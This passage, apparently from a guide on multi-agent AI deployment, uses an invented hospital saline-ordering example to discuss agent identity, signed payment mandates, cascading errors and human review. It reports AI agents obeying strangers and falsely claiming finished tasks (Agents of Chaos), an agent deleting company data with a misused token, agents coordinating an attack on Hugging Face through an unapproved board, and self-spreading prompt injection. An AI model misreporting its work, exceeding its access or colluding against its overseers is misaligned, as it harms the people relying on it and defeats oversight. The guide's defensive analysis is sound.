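The economic part of the argument is convincing, at least for reading and copying data. It is less convincing for purchases, because a supplier that cannot block agents from its website by technical means can still close a customer's account. The hospital should get the supplier's agreement before letting an agent order through the supplier's website, because losing its saline supply would be worse than ordering without automation.

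## Checking who the other agent is and what it may do

A supplier that has agreed to take orders from the hospital's agent still needs a way to recognise that agent when an order arrives. With a human buyer, a login is usually enough. The supplier assumes that whoever typed the password is the buyer, that she works for the hospital, and that the hospital lets her order saline. The login answers three separate questions at once:

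- Which person or agent is this?
- For whom does it act?
- Did that principal permit this particular action?

If the buyer lends her password to a purchasing agent, the supplier's records show the agent's orders as coming from her. The supplier cannot tell whether she placed an order herself, the agent placed it, or another program found the password in a file and used it. The password is also not evidence that she wanted that particular order.

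An access token can grant less access than a password, but most tokens work for whoever holds them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a valid token that the company had created for something else.

| What the agent presents (invented example) | Which agent is it? | For whom does it act? | Was this order permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer's password | Unknown, because it looks like the buyer | The hospital, unless someone stole the password | Unknown, beyond what the buyer's account allows |
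| An access token | Unknown, if several programs can read the token | The hospital, unless someone copied the token | Only as far as the token's limits go |
| A secret key of its own | Whichever agent holds the key | Unknown, unless the hospital has vouched for the key | Unknown |
| Its own key and a signed mandate | Whichever agent holds the key | Whoever signed the mandate | Yes, if the order is within the signed limits |

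### Agents that obeyed strangers

An agent also has to know whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this in February with six agents, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service where other people could message it. The agents could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used them and tried to make them fail, for example by impersonating someone or hiding instructions in material the agents would read.

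The study describes eleven cases. Agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, and were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the machine showed that it had not. Other attempts to misuse the agents failed. For instance, agents refused to help forge emails and rejected one attempt at manipulation.

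These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and chose which cases to present. The agents also had far more freedom than a purchasing agent needs, but a purchasing agent has the same difficulty telling its owner's messages from a stranger's. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority.

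Suppose the hospital's agent receives an email signed "Dana, Main stores" that asks it to double tonight's order. Anyone can type that name, but the harness can check whether the email came from Dana's authenticated staff account and whether Dana is allowed to change orders. The order tool can then refuse any change that hasn't passed both checks, even if the email leads the model to request it.

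### A signed mandate, step by step

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is a method for proving to a merchant that a customer authorised an agent's purchase. Work on the standard continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version.

AP2 relies on digital signatures. Software computes a signature from a document and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes a single character of the document, the check fails.

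There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how much it may pay and to whom, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the customer is present, she approves the finished cart and its price. Otherwise, she approves "open" mandates beforehand. These contain only limits, and the agent later produces "closed" mandates for a specific purchase.

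For the saline order, the open mandates might look like this in simplified form (the contents are invented):

```
Checkout mandate (open)
  merchant:   the saline supplier
  item:       saline-0.9-1L, case
  quantity:   100

Payment mandate (open)
  payee:      the saline supplier
  maximum:    $5,000

In both
  agent key:  the purchasing agent's public key
  expires:    12 October 2026, 18:00
```

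The purchase would then go as follows:

1. Draft. The purchasing agent writes the two open mandates from the ward's request.
2. Approval. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows them to the hospital's buyer. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them. She can now leave.
3. Cart. The agent arranges the order with the supplier, whose software returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
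4. Closing. The agent's software writes the closed mandates and signs them with the agent's own key. Both contain a hash of the supplier's checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout.
5. Payment check. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the signatures, the payee and the amount. It then issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. Merchant's check. The supplier's software checks that the closed mandate matches its current cart and obeys every limit in the open one. If it does not recognise a limit, it has to treat that limit as broken. The supplier's payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this cart.
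7. Receipts. The supplier and the processor each return a signed receipt, whether the purchase succeeded or failed.

If the agent now confuses bags with cases while filling the cart, two checks block the order. The wallet rejects the $60,000 payment because the maximum is $5,000, and the supplier's software rejects the 1,200 cases because the mandate allows 100.

The mandates and receipts remain as evidence, and the hashes linking them let an investigator confirm later which cart the payment was for and which limits applied. But the payment mandate lists only the amount, the payee and the payment method, with a hash in place of the items. A bank that wants to know whether the disputed flight was to Melbourne or Brisbane needs the checkout mandate, which the merchant and the agent hold. AP2 does not yet include an automatic way to request it, and leaves handling disputes to others.

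Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, which covers the use of AP2 within a wider shopping standard, specifies that the mandates are active only if both the business and the agent's platform have declared support for them.

### What a valid signature cannot show

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. A malicious web page might still get an agent to choose a bad product, but the signed limits restrict the damage.

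This is a sensible design, but it works only if the limits are right, and the agent drafts them. Suppose the agent confuses bags with cases in the first step, before the buyer signs. The draft then allows 1,200 cases and $60,000. If she approves it without noticing, every later check will pass, and the evidence will show that she authorised the purchase. Signed mandates therefore guard only against mistakes made after the signature and earlier ones that the user notices on the screen. The documentation presents them more broadly, as the answer to agents that invent details or misunderstand the user.

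Loose limits cause a similar problem. A mandate for "one flight on Tuesday, under $400" would permit the flight to Brisbane.

AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to obtain the customer's consent on its own screen and sign with its own key instead of the customer's. The supplier then has to trust that the company obtained consent properly.

The agent's key identifies whoever controls the key, not the agent's model or instructions. If the hospital replaced its agent's model, the signatures would look the same. AP2 leaves the question of which agents a merchant should trust to the surrounding shopping protocol.

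### Ten orders, each within its limit

An agent can pass part of its task and authority to other agents. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $5,000 on an order. A ward needs 100 cases of saline, and the usual supplier has run out. The agent starts ten sub-agents, sends each to a different distributor, and allows each to spend $2,000. All ten find saline at $50 a case and buy 40 cases each, so the hospital spends $20,000 on 400 cases.

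| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each sub-agent's limit | A $2,000 order with a $2,000 limit | All ten orders pass |
| The hospital's limit per order | A $2,000 order with a $5,000 limit | All ten orders pass |
| A total for the ward's request | The running total with $5,000 | Two orders pass, and the third would bring the total to $6,000, so it fails |

No distributor could have noticed, because each received one small order. Only the hospital, or a payment company that handled all ten purchases, could have added up the orders.

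The simplest remedy is to divide the money in advance, so that the sub-agents' limits never add up to more than the original $5,000. Ten sub-agents would get $500 each, but one that finds 40 cases could then buy only ten. Alternatively, all ten can draw on one shared budget. This is more flexible, but a single program has to deduct each amount before the order goes out, or several sub-agents could spend the same remaining $2,000.

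The hospital also needs a daily spending limit. An agent stuck in a loop that placed a $5,000 order every minute would spend $2.4 million in an eight-hour day without exceeding its limit per order. The hospital normally spends about $225,000 a day, so a daily limit of $300,000 would stop the loop after 60 orders. The hospital still needs a limit on the total for each request, because the daily limit would probably not have stopped the ten sub-agents, whose extra $15,000 is small compared with a normal day's spending.

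AP2 supports both kinds of limit. An "amount range" restricts each payment, while a "budget" restricts the total when an agent may use the same mandate repeatedly. (The documentation defines the amount range in cents but gives an example in dollars. A hospital that enters "5000" should make sure that the software does not take it to mean $50.)

The current version of AP2 does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so each sub-agent with its own key would need its own mandate, with a separate budget. AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second purchase while the first is pending, but the agent's own software has to enforce this. Payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but do not have to. Since the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker, a hospital should choose a payment company that does reject them.

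### Who can act when something goes wrong

The hospital could fix on its own the problem of the ten sub-agents, because it controls all of them. It has less power over the supplier's sales agent and none over a stranger's. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers on this basis.

| Tier | In the invented saline example | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all the agents | The hospital's purchasing agent, its sub-agents and its payment agent | The hospital, which can inspect, change or stop any of them |
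| Several organisations share rules | The agents of the hospital, supplier and carrier, under an agreement that covers them all | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared systems for problems between them |
| No common authority | The purchasing agent and the agent of a distributor it found online | Each side for its own agent only |

Reid and colleagues compare the middle tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though two national regulators are involved, because both countries follow a shared framework. An agreement for agents could cover testing, disclosure and disputes, and its members could share systems for identity and monitoring. Shared monitoring matters because there are some failures that no single member can see. For example, if two suppliers' agents keep matching each other's price rises, each supplier sees only its own agent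 responding to the market.

An ordinary supply contract probably does not create this kind of framework, since it may set prices and delivery dates without mentioning agents. The tier also depends on the least governed participant. If the supplier's agent books an unknown carrier, the hospital has an agreement with the supplier's agent but no influence over the carrier's.

Where there is no common authority, the hospital can restrict what its own agent may do, or let it deal only with agents that have been shown to follow the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call the second approach polycentric governance. It needs public infrastructure that is not yet widely established, such as registers of agents' identities.

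Such registers would also have to deal with Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many. A dishonest distributor could create 50 fake customers that all praise its saline. A hospital allowed to reserve three delivery slots could take 30 by using ten names. Linking every agent's identity to its principal would let the supplier see that all ten names belong to one hospital and apply a single limit.

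The US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Shapira and colleagues, its priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security. The announcement set an agenda but gave suppliers no finished standard to apply. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

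### Amazon v. Perplexity: whose permission counts?

A website's owner might not want an agent there, even if the site could identify the agent and verify its mandate. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. One question in the case is whether the assistant needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

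Amazon accuses Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon also claims that Perplexity disguised its shopping agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports. Perplexity argues that people may use whatever AI they want, and says Amazon objects because agents "don't have eyeballs" to see its advertising.

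On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case between the two companies continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access, because Perplexity had continued after Amazon formally told it to stop. On this view, the customer's permission could not override Amazon's refusal. An appeal court suspended the ban while it considered the case.

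That court, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (2026). According to the court's description, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. This mattered because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, applies to a person who "accesses" a computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court treated the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accessed Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the court reached the same conclusion under California's equivalent law.

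Amazon tried again to have the assistant barred, but the appeal court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since amended its lawsuit. In the latest ruling, a federal judge in California removed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, as Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

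For now, the customer's permission is probably enough under these anti-hacking laws when the requests come from the customer's own browser. The August decision was about whether Amazon was likely to win, so it is not a final judgment. Its reasoning may not protect an agent that contacts the site from a vendor's servers, as a hospital's purchasing agent might.

The decision also does not oblige a site to serve agents. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, companies will probably rely more on their terms of service instead.

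Amazon reasonably wants to know when a customer is using an agent, and the six banks want the same disclosure. Perplexity's supporters also have a point, because the power to refuse every agent would help dominant platforms stay closed. Requiring agents to identify themselves would meet Amazon's concern but also make agents easier to block.

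## Tracing how a failure passes from agent to agent

A signed mandate lets the supplier confirm that the hospital permitted an order, but the order can still be wrong. Once other agents have acted on it, correcting the first agent no longer corrects the mistake. Engineers call it a cascade when a failure in one agent or system causes failures in others.

Early research sorted such failures by type. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) listed 14 types in three groups: poor specifications, misunderstandings between agents, and failure to check the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that several teams had independently arrived at overlapping categories. The 2025 list is still useful for labelling a failed run, though it is based on models that are now old. How a failure spreads matters more to a deployer,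 because a fix for one route often does nothing for another.

### An error that later agents accept as fact

In this invented case, a ward needs 12 cases of saline (144 bags). The supplier's order API is down, so the hospital's purchasing agent orders "12 units" by message.

1. The supplier's sales agent takes a unit to be a bag and prepares 12 bags, which is one case.
2. The carrier's agent books a small parcel and later records "12 units delivered".
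3. The payment agent compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. All three give 12 units, so it pays the $50.
4. The hospital's stock program adds 12 to the saline count, which it keeps in cases.
5. The purchasing agent reads the count the next morning, finds plenty of saline and orders none.

The payment agent's seemingly thorough check could not catch the error, because the delivery record and the invoice both repeat the quantity in the faulty message. Only the ward's note or a person counting the bags could have exposed it. By the fifth step, what began as a short delivery has become a reason not to order more.

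A simple formula gives a first estimate of how often a chain of agents gets everything right. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*, and the steps fail independently, then:

```
chance that every step succeeds = r^n

0.98^6  = 0.89
0.98^20 = 0.67
```

If six agents handled each order and each agent was right 98% of the time, about one order in nine would contain an error. With twenty agents, about one in three would.

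Real chains can do better than this. If the same 2% of orders confuse all six agents, perhaps because the ward's note is ambiguous, the other 98% go through without a mistake. A later agent may also correct an earlier one. But chains can also do worse, because an agent's 98% success rate usually comes from tests with clean inputs. One agent's vague but acceptable message may make the next agent more likely to fail. If reliability dropped by one percentage point at each step, from 98% for the first agent to 93% for the sixth, all six steps would succeed only 76% of the time. The hospital can avoid the assumption by counting how many finished deliveries match the ward's original note.

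Later agents may correct few of the errors passed to them. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that system, a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors.

Agents can pass on errors through shared files as well as through messages. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event, and one of them, running OpenAI's o3, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with the list's name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They spent four days looking for it, more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told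 them that it did not exist.

To prevent such misunderstandings, Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. A required "unit" field that accepts only "bag" or "case" would have rejected the purchasing agent's message, but it would not catch an agent entering "bag" by mistake. Sending the ward's original note with the order helps catch that error, because it gives the receiving side something from outside the chain to compare with.

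### False agreement

Agents that discuss a question can settle on a wrong answer because each treats the others' agreement as evidence. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a single false claim spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. Some of the frameworks pass work from one agent to the next, some route it through a manager, and some let every agent read everything.

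The researchers put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks the notice reached every agent, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. It passed from one agent to the next when they were arranged in a line, but where all the agents read each other's messages, it had reached almost all of them by the third message.

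How far the false claim spread depended heavily on where it started. In the two frameworks with a manager, a claim that began with the manager reached all the agents. One that began with a worker reached about 10% of the agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread further only if the manager passed it on.

Xie and colleagues also say that errors become harder to correct as work proceeds. This is plausible, since later work builds on earlier work, but their measurement supports it only weakly. They counted how many rounds of faulty output had accumulated before a correction at step two, four or six. That number will almost always be higher for a later correction, whether or not the agents resist being corrected.

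A second experiment gave a milder result for errors that lacked apparent authority. When the researchers inserted a false claim into an ordinary message without supporting context, it almost never reached the final result in most settings, though the rate went as high as 47%. When they presented the same sort of claim as company policy, it reached the final result in 85–100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32–52% in the sixth.

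Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how an added error affected agents' final answers. They used three open models from the Qwen family and six ways of arranging agents, including a line, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. They answered each question once normally and once with an error added, either to the input they all shared or to one agent's input.

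| Where the error went in | Average fall in accuracy, by model |
|---|---|
| The input that all agents shared | 16–27 percentage points |
| One agent's input | About 2–4 percentage points |

The largest model was the most accurate when its agents received no errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21–33 points when they all received the same error. The drop also depended on how the agents were arranged. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when every agent could message every other, but only from 34% to 28% when the agents worked in rounds of feedback.

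An error reached every agent in the first study but barely affected the answers in the second. The studies differed in where they put the error and what they counted. Xie and colleagues put their notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models generally treat as authoritative, and counted the agents that used it. Yu and colleagues put theirs in one agent's ordinary input and counted wrong answers. The first study's plain claims are a closer comparison with the second study, and there the results agree, since most of those claims died out. Agents often reject a stray error from another agent, but they are much worse at rejecting one that comes with authority or reaches all of them at once.

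The hospital therefore has most reason to guard its standing instructions and shared records. A wrong pack size in the item catalogue reaches every agent that looks it up, while the same error in one message may do little harm.

When agents vote on an answer, Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the other agents' answers from each agent until it has given its own, and assigning one agent to disagree. Both measures are easy to implement, but they only limit the agents' influence on each other, so they cannot help if all the agents start with the same mistake.

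### Feedback loops

An error can also grow when an agent's output comes back to it as input. In a well-known case from 2011, two Amazon sellers using ordinary pricing programs were asking absurd prices for *The Making of a Fly*, a book about fly biology. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed and worked out the programs' rules from the daily price changes. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if a customer ordered.

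Each rule makes some business sense, but together they multiplied the price on every round:

```
1.270589 × 0.9983 = 1.2684 per round

$100 × 1.2684^52 = about $23.4 million
```

At one round a day, a $100 book passes $23 million in under two months.

The number in such a loop grows every round if the effects of all the steps multiply to more than 1, and shrinks if they multiply to less than 1. With one seller multiplying by 0.9983, any markup above 0.17% by the other was enough to make prices climb. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the climb, and a $200 ceiling would have stopped it on the third round.

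The loop on Amazon was easy to spot because the result was ridiculous, but a slower one might pass for normal business. Suppose the hospital adds a forecasting agent that, to be safe, sets each month's saline target 10% above the previous month's orders, and the purchasing agent orders that amount. Monthly orders grow from 100 cases to 314 after a year (1.1^12 = 3.14), although the wards use no more than before. A buyer who compares each order with the previous month's will see nothing odd, because the increase is small.

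The hospital could cap the order, but it would do better to base the forecast on what the wards used. That would end the loop, because orders would no longer affect the next target. In the Flash Crash and the bullwhip effect, programs or people also responded to trades or orders that did not reflect final demand.

### Instructions that spread through messages

Prompt injection becomes more serious when the injected text also causes an agent to pass it on to other agents, which may then do the same. The spread grows only if each affected agent affects more than one other on average, as with retaliation between two states' cyber agents.

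In a hypothetical example, an affected agent sends an instruction to 20 others. If 10% of them follow it and forward it in the same way, each agent affects two more, and the tenth generation contains 1,024 agents. If better filtering cuts the 10% to 4%, each agent affects only 0.8 others on average and the spread soon stops, so filtering can prevent an epidemic without being perfect. Imperfect filtering would still be a poor defence for a single agent that can make large payments, because one successful attack may be enough to cause a large loss.

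Xie and colleagues use a similar calculation for false claims in a fixed group of agents. In a group where every agent has the same number of readers, the early growth is:

```
growth per round = 1 - d + (b × k)

b = chance that one agent's message makes a reader adopt the claim
k = number of agents that read each agent's messages
d = chance that an agent drops the claim
```

The claim spreads if *b* × *k* is larger than *d*. (For less regular groups, the researchers replace *k* with the spectral radius, a measure calculated from the whole table of links.)

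In their experiments with agents that all read each other's messages, the best fit was *b* = 0.37 and *d* = 0.025. In a group of five, each agent has four readers, so *b* × *k* is 1.48. Because 1.48 is greater than 1, the claim would still spread even if every agent dropped it after each round (*d* = 1), as agents would pick it up again from each other. Clearing one agent's memory at a time is therefore unlikely to work while the rest keep sending messages, so it is better to pause the messages first. The researchers describe the formula as a rough guide, and they fitted its values to the spread of false claims, so the values may not hold for instructions.

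Fewer links between agents and more restrictive message formats both lower the average. An order that consists of an item code, a number and a date has much less room for an instruction than one with a free-text "notes" field.

Agents may also find links to each other that nobody gave them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents from OpenAI used an unapproved message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents under test exchanged messages there and about 700 of them joined the attack. The count does not show how many joined because of a message, since agents with the same task may arrive at the same plan separately.

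### Correlated failure

Agents can fail together without exchanging anything, if they depend on the same thing. Take 100 agents that each fail on 1% of days.

| | Average number of failures a day | Chance that ten or more fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| The agents fail independently | 1 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| One shared cause fails all 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

The average is the same in both rows, so a report on average reliability would not show the difference. A supplier can easily cope with one hospital's agent failing each day, but it may not cope if 100 hospitals' agents all misread the same catalogue update on the same morning.

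The shared cause may be a model, a vendor's standard instructions, a data source or a cloud region, as in the AWS outage. Models from different companies also make some of the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

This weakens one of the most common safeguards, which is to have several agents do the same work and take the majority answer. If three agents each misread 10% of orders independently, the majority is wrong on only 2.8% of them. If all three misread the same orders in the same way, the majority is wrong on 10%. The hospital would then have paid for two extra agents that catch no errors, and their unanimous votes would make the wrong answers look more reliable.

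Using different models helps somewhat, but the agents in the AI Village ran on models from more than one company and still searched for the same imaginary list. Using a different source of information may help more. Three agents that read the same faulty catalogue will probably agree on the wrong pack size whichever models they run on, but a simple program that compares the order with last month's deliveries could catch the error.

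### How much checks between agents help

Some groups of agents don't make errors worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, and the current version covers 260. The tasks include financial analysis, web research, programming and planning. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

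In the "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and the software joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" teams, one agent assigned work to the others and reviewed it. In the "decentralised" teams, the agents debated with each other. The "hybrid" teams had a central agent, and the other agents also messaged each other directly.

The study is best known for reporting that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. Both figures are still in the current version, but they are easy to misread. They are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They do not mean that a team gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks.

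The current version also defines a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues report values of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply slightly lower ratios, shown in the last column.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Average turns | Error amplification in the working record | Failure rate compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
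| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the amplification figure did not by itself predict success to a statistically significant degree. (Some later papers credit 17.2 and 4.4 to Cemri and colleagues, who did not produce them.)

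Teams whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. Teams without these checks made 4.6% more than a single agent. Centralised and decentralised teams also made fewer numerical errors, including faulty unit conversions like the one in the saline order, but hybrid teams made more.

Yet the checked teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent. This is partly because a centralised team took almost four times as many turns, and with a fixed budget, each turn used for coordination leaves less for the task.

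Results also varied widely by task, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, centralised teams did 81% better than a single agent, because different agents could study filings, news and operations at the same time. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and made the item. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see.

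Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents rarely help once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold comes from six sets of tasks, so a hospital should not treat it as a rule, but it is a good reason to try one agent first. An order for saline is a short sequence of steps that depend on each other, so it resembles the planning task more than the financial one.

Checks can be much more effective when they are able to block a message. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back to the agent that wrote them. Depending on the setting, it either looks up uncertain claims or labels them and passes them on. The filter kept the planted error out of 89–94% of final results on average, and out of 58% in the worst case. With no protection, about 2% of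 final results were free of the error.

Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it was much less effective, at 32%. When the researchers left the filter's detection on but removed its ability to block, the figure fell to 3%, so alerts that nobody and nothing acted on gave almost no protection. The filter also slowed the system down. An average run took two and a half to three and a half minutes with it, compared with about 40 seconds without any protection.

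### Drawing the dependency map

A deployer can look for all five mechanisms before anything goes wrong by drawing a map of what depends on what.

1. List every agent, program, person and shared record that an order touches. Include those that belong to other organisations, even if their workings are unknown.
2. Draw an arrow from one to another wherever something the first produces can change what the second does. An agent that updates a stock count gets an arrow to the count, and the count gets an arrow to every agent that reads it.
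3. Beside each arrow, note whether the information travels in fixed fields or free text, and what the receiver compares it with.
4. Beside each agent, write down its model, its vendor, the source of its instructions and the data it relies on.
5. Compare the map with the logs from a few weeks of real work, and add any link that the designers did not expect.

The last step needs logs that identify each agent separately and record what it received as well as what it did. Reid and colleagues recommend a graph of the traffic between agents, which software can draw from such logs. The hospital will have no logs from the supplier or the carrier, so it has to ask them which agents produced their replies and which records those agents used.

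For the invented saline order, the main part of the map looks like this:

```
ward's note
    |
    v
purchasing agent --> sales agent --> carrier's agent
    ^                                      |
    |                                      v
stock record <-- stock program <-- delivery record

|

v
                                     payment agent --> bank
```

A diagram showing only messages would trace the order as far as the carrier. Adding the records shows a loop from the purchasing agent through the delivery and stock records and back. Through this loop, "12 units" returned to the purchasing agent the next morning as a reason not to order.

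The hospital can now trace one wrong value at a time through the map. It starts with "12 units" at the purchasing agent, follows the arrows, and checks at each one whether anything would reveal the mistake. Nothing would, because the ward's note has an arrow only to the first agent. An arrow from the note to the payment agent would let that agent compare the delivery with what the ward requested.

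| What to look for on the map | Mechanism | In the saline example |
|---|---|---|
| A long path with no comparison to an outside source | An error accepted as fact | The quantity passes from the order to the payment, and nobody counts the bags |
| One agent or record with arrows to many others | False agreement | Every agent takes the pack size from the same catalogue |
| Arrows that lead back to their starting point | A feedback loop | The forecast depends on past orders |
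| Free text that one agent can send to many | Spreading instructions | The "notes" field on an order |
| The same model or data source beside several agents | Correlated failure | The payment agent runs on the same model as the purchasing agent |

Yu and colleagues offer some evidence that such a map can help predict effects that aren't visible from looking at it. They measured how strongly each agent reacted to an error in its input, then combined the measurements along the map's arrows to predict the effect on the final answer. Their predicted ranking of which conditions would suffer most had a correlation of about 0.84 with the actual ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. In an exploratory test with one agent deliberately disabled, the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method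 that used only each agent's own change in output.

The researchers had complete control of the question-answering agents they studied, and they used a language model to score the errors. A hospital can measure its own agent this way but not the supplier's, and it can treat every input from outside as a possible source of wrong values.

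## Deciding what a person must review

A dependency map shows where a wrong value can pass unchecked from agent to agent. An organisation can have a person review actions at those points, but people take minutes to review what agents do in seconds. If its agents are busy, the organisation has to choose which actions a person reviews, and when.

### Before, during or after the action

With prior approval, the harness or the receiving system holds an action until a person approves it. With monitoring, a person or a program watches actions as they happen and can interrupt them. With later review, somebody reads the records of finished actions and corrects what they still can.

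| Harm (invented examples) | Prior approval | Monitoring | Review afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cryptocurrency payment to a forged account | Can prevent it | Almost always too late | Can only prevent the next one |
| An order for 1,200 cases of saline instead of 100 | Can prevent it | Can cancel it until the truck leaves | Can arrange a return, at a cost |
| Patient records sent to the wrong company | Can prevent it | Can stop the rest of the transfer | Can only warn the patients |
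| A supplier that raises its price by 1% every week | Unlikely to help, because each order looks normal | May help if a program tracks prices | Has the best chance, because the trend is visible |

Of the three, review afterwards is the least effective against a single irreversible mistake but the most effective at catching gradual drift. Even a hospital that approves every order individually needs someone to read the month's orders together.

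Monitoring works only if the person has enough time and the means to stop the agent. If a manager sees a bad order on her screen but has to ring the IT department to halt it, she is in practice reviewing it afterwards.

### How much a reviewer can read

The hypothetical hospital's AI purchasing agent places about 45 orders a day. At three minutes each, a buyer could check them all in two and a quarter hours. Checking every order may well be the right choice for a hospital of that size.

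A larger buyer can't do this so easily. Suppose a hospital group's agents place orders and make payments 2,400 times a day, and 24 of these actions are wrong. Checking every action at three minutes each takes 120 hours, a full day's work for 15 people. Checking only the largest 5%, which is 120 actions, takes one person six hours. If six of the 24 errors are among those 120 and the reviewer catches 70% of the errors she sees, she stops about four and misses about 20.

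| What the group reviews each day | Time | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,400 actions | 120 hours | 17 | 7 |
| The largest 120 | 6 hours | 4 | 20 |
| 120 chosen by better criteria, which include 12 of the errors | 6 hours | 8 | 16 |

Whether full review is worth the money depends on what an error costs. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the additional 114 hours cost about $4,300 and catch about 13 more errors, or roughly $340 for each. That is worth spending to catch a misdirected $8,000 payment, but not to catch an error that makes a box of gloves arrive a day late. Reviewing the largest actions catches a larger share of the losses than of the errors, since the six errors among them may cost more than the other 18 together.

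The top row is probably too optimistic. It assumes that 15 people catch 70% of errors when each reads 160 actions a day and 99 in 100 are fine. Among the largest 120 actions, one in 20 is wrong, which gives the reviewer more reason to keep looking.

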